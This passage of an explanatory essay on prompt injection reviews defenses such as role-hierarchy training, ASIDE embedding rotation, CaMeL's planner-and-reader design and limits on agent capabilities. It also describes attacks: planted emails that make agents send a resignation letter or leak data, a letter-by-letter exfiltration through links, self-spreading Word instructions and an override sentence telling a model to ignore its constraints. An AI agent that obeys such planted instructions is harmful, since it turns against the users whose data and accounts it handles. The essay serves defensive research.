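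The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the human comparison. It argues that phishing exploits inattention and trust, which training can improve, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in the model's architecture that only the developer can repair, so OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users. The point about responsibility is a good one, but it does not show that the comparison misdescribes how the attack works, and the role-probe results suggest that the comparison is fairly accurate. OpenAI's March 2026 article also puts much of the burden on whoever designs the system. It likens an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it uses other software to cap the refunds.

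The two comparisons imply different things about whether prompt injection can be fixed. If it is like the blue box, filters and warnings will keep failing until commands have a path that outside text cannot reach, and then even well-written attacks will stop working. If it is like deceiving an employee, no fix will end it. Training will make the attacks rarer, and limits on what the agent can do will have to contain the rest. David C gives much the same advice without comparing the model to a person, calling it an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that outsiders can always trick it into misusing. Where an organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that the application may not be a good use for a language model.

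For today's models, the employee seems the better analogy, since an unforgeable label has not been enough. That could change, because engineers can retrain or redesign a model in ways they cannot change a person. But Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, doubts that better recognition of roles would end the problem, since people have never recognized one another's roles infallibly either. Even a complete fix like the telephone network's would cover only commands. An assistant that never obeyed a command in an email could still rely on a false statement in one, such as a notice that a supplier has changed its bank account.

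## Can a language model be given a separate channel for commands?

Once the Bell System had moved its signals to a data link, no equipment on the voice path responded to tones. Developers have tried to give language models a similar separation in two ways. Some change the model itself, so that it processes outside text differently from the user's instructions. Others build software around the model to limit what outside text can affect.

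### Training a model to rank its sources

Inside the model, developers usually train it to rank roles. They write examples in which two sources give conflicting instructions and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues began this in 2024 by training GPT-3.5 on made-up conflicts between three ranks, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Providers still rely on such training, though *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which the ranking was brittle.

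A model that resists attacks after this training may have learned to identify who is speaking, or only what attacks usually look like. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They trained a GPT-3.5 model on conflicts of this kind and gave it developer instructions to refuse certain requests, such as advice on specific investments. Then they added a sentence, from either the user or the developer, telling the model to ignore the constraints and give users what they asked for. The model should follow that sentence only when it comes from the developer, who is entitled to lift their own rule. The trained model refused 99.8 percent of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2 percent when it came from the developer. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100 and 74 percent of the time, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

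To find out which cues a model picks up, the team trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on about 2,300 harmless examples and then attacked it. The model had learned two shortcuts, one of which was to rely on the type of task. It obeyed a user's request to check some grammar, apparently because similar tasks had come from the developer in training. When the team swapped the developer's text with the user's, the model's answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of hijacking attempts the model resisted from 33 to 72 percent.

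The retrained model then relied on the other shortcut, position, and treated whatever text was nearest the beginning of the input as authoritative. Placing one or two bland sentences before the developer's real instruction cut the model's success against one simple attack from 100 percent to below 50 percent.

Wang and colleagues could have patched this shortcut too, but they expected others to appear. They suspected that role tags were too weak a signal. A model also numbers its tokens to keep track of their order, so the team skipped several hundred numbers between the developer's text and the user's. This reduced the model's reliance on both shortcuts, whereas training it on strengthened tags had little effect.

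### A different form for every data token

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark every token of outside text. A model begins by looking up each token in a table, which gives it an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. In an ordinary model, the word "transfer" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. ASIDE gives it a second one when it arrives as data, by rotating the original:

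(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

The rule rotates each pair of numbers by 90 degrees. The new embedding is at right angles to the old one, but rotated embeddings keep the same distances from one another, which preserves the relations between the words' meanings. The team tried eight angles on one model, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

The software that assembles the input decides which tokens to rotate. An email program would label the user's request as instructions and every email as data. Nothing an attacker writes in an email, including imitation tags, can stop the software from rotating the email's tokens.

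The model still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues modified six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they gave the same training to unmodified models, using special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data.

Their main test used 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text. The team inserted an unrelated command into each pair, once in the instruction and once in the text. A model scored well if it carried out the command in the first case and ignored it in the second. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. On Qwen 3 8B, the score rose from 45 to 71 percent. The models did their ordinary tasks about as well as before, except that Mistral 7B got worse on one of the two measures.

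Prompt injections succeeded less often with ASIDE but did not stop. Averaged over the models, the success rates of four sets of indirect attacks, in which the command sits in a document, fell from 15 to 5 percent, from 15 to 9, from 46 to 28 and from 45 to 36. One type of attack resembled a blue box in that it copied the application's own format, faking a finished answer followed by a new instruction. One version of this attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 84 percent of attempts with ASIDE and 85 percent without it. Against Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, the success rate over all the attacks in the same set fell from 45 to 8 percent.

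The model could tell the two kinds of token apart. A simple classifier reading its internal activations identified data tokens with 100 percent accuracy from the first layer. The model also carried out injected commands almost twice as often when their embeddings were left unrotated, which shows that the rotation affected its behavior.

But the rotation is only one more input to the calculation. The same layers process rotated and unrotated tokens, and nothing in the network lets the rotated ones inform the answer while blocking them from acting as commands. The model learns that difference from examples, and learns it imperfectly. In Llama 3.1 8B, an internal feature that responds to instructions was active on 39 percent of the tokens in injected commands without ASIDE and on 15 percent with it. A telephone office with common-channel signaling didn't have to tell commands from speech, because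 the commands travelled on a separate link.

These tests covered single exchanges with small models. Agents work over many turns, and Zverev and colleagues left those for later research.

### A plan written before anyone opens the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with two models. One plans and never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

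1. The planning model receives the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, has the second model extract Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents came from an untrusted source.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
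4. The interpreter stores the result and records that it came from the email, which makes the address untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user already knows the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains a command to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The second model may well be fooled, but it cannot forward anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues point out in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that the injection can only change the value that the second model returns. Willison's 2023 design had only this protection, so an attacker could still replace Bob's address with their own and receive the reminder, or a confidential document. CaMeL also records where each value came from, which is meant to catch this substitution.

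CaMeL takes its commands before any outside text arrives, much as a local telephone office accepts digits only during call setup. Unlike the office, CaMeL still needs information from what arrives later, in this case Bob's address.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completes 77 percent of the tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), and almost no attacks succeed. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

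They also found gaps in CaMeL's record-keeping. Suppose a program marks a customer as "rich" and removes the mark only if the customer's secret balance is below some limit. CaMeL updates its records only for steps that run, so if the balance is high and the removal is skipped, it still treats the mark as public, even though the mark now reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built a system whose tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL does without its checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. So at least some of the drop in tasks completed by CaMeL comes from its particular design and not from the separation itself.

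Somebody also has to write and update the policies, and users have to answer the requests for approval. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who get many such requests start to approve them without thinking. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, researchers slipped one clearly dangerous command into the permission requests that 1,053 paid testers were answering, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.

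### When the data has to decide the next step

Many tasks do not allow a complete plan in advance. An online shop may ask a customer to log in before paying, or a website may email a code that the agent has to enter. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They built a test of 60 tasks in which the agent always has to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, some of the results were:

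| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 (a filter for suspicious text) | 60% | 27% |
| DRIFT (a plan that a checker may amend) | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, and the same happened with the three other models that Li and colleagues tried. They had chosen only tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle, so the result doesn't show how CaMeL would do on typical tasks. It does show that the separation depends on knowing the steps beforehand. A version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta had trained to prefer the user's instructions offered a better balance, completing 55 percent of the tasks while 9 percent of attacks succeeded. However, Li and colleagues used a standard attack that they concede is weak against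 the latest models.

One way around the problem is to plan for every likely situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planner writes a program with about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for an AgentDojo task, and a second model identifies from the screen which branch applies. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models without such protection. An attacker cannot add a branch, but can use a misleading image to make the second model select an existing one that suits the attacker. In one case the agent clicked an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

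CaMeL is also vulnerable to false values, because it checks where a value came from but cannot check whether it is true. If the email gave the wrong meeting time and the user had asked to include the time, Bob could receive a wrong reminder even though the system worked as designed. Some values can be checked independently. *ConfGuard*, a system for agents that schedule machine maintenance, compares each value with a physical model of the machine and rejects readings that the machine could not produce. No comparable model exists for a supplier's new bank account number, though a company can telephone the supplier to confirm it.

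### Limiting what one agent can combine

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) also proposes a simpler precaution for people who put together their own agents, which is to avoid giving any one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a planted command, collect the data and send it away. Removing any one of them prevents this, even if the model tries to follow the command.

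The rule is hard to apply because useful assistants tend to need all three conditions, and an email account supplies them at once. It also covers data theft better than other harm, since an agent that cannot send anything out may still delete files. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the standards group OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that attacks had already worked with only two of the conditions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

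Outside communication can also be hard to recognize. Anthropic's Claude has a tool for opening web pages, and in ordinary chats the company restricted it to addresses the user had typed or a search had returned. This kept a planted command from making Claude put private data into a new address and open it. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul described a website that used this exception to get the user's name out of Claude one letter at a time, with a link for each letter. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

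### Attackers who adapt

Most of these success rates come from attacks that nobody adjusted to the defense. The telephone companies faced callers who experimented until something worked, and anyone who deploys an agent will face attackers who do the same. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with attacks they repeatedly revised to get past each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

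The leading models have become much harder to attack since then. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes two tests from the summer of 2026. In the first, about 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails trying to make an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret, and none succeeded. In the second, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with a separate classifier reviewing their actions.

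Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker looks for other kinds. Willison welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation, and he still advised against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage.

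Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 that he said worked 80 percent of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a harmful file from the same archive. A reader pointed out that Claude had never obeyed a planted command, so this was not prompt injection in the strict sense. Better separation of commands from data would not have prevented the attack. Rehberger advised running such agents in an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys.

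Other products are less well defended. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot alter a new document and copy the instructions into it, spreading the attack from file to file. Microsoft had had 144 days to respond, but no available fix covered the whole class of attack.

### Does anyone expect a complete fix?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, compares prompt injection with online scams and says that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It trained a language model to write injections, test them on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and try again. In one attack the model found, the user asks for an out-of-office reply,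 and the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks the model has found, and repeats the process.

This is more like the Bell System's years of detecting blue boxes than its eventual change of signaling. But it may help OpenAI more than detection helped the telephone company, because one round of training protects every user of the agent.

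David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also thinks that a complete fix may never come. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. ASIDE comes closest to supplying one, and its results so far support this.

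David C therefore recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major designs to use them. He also repeats a rule of thumb, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do.
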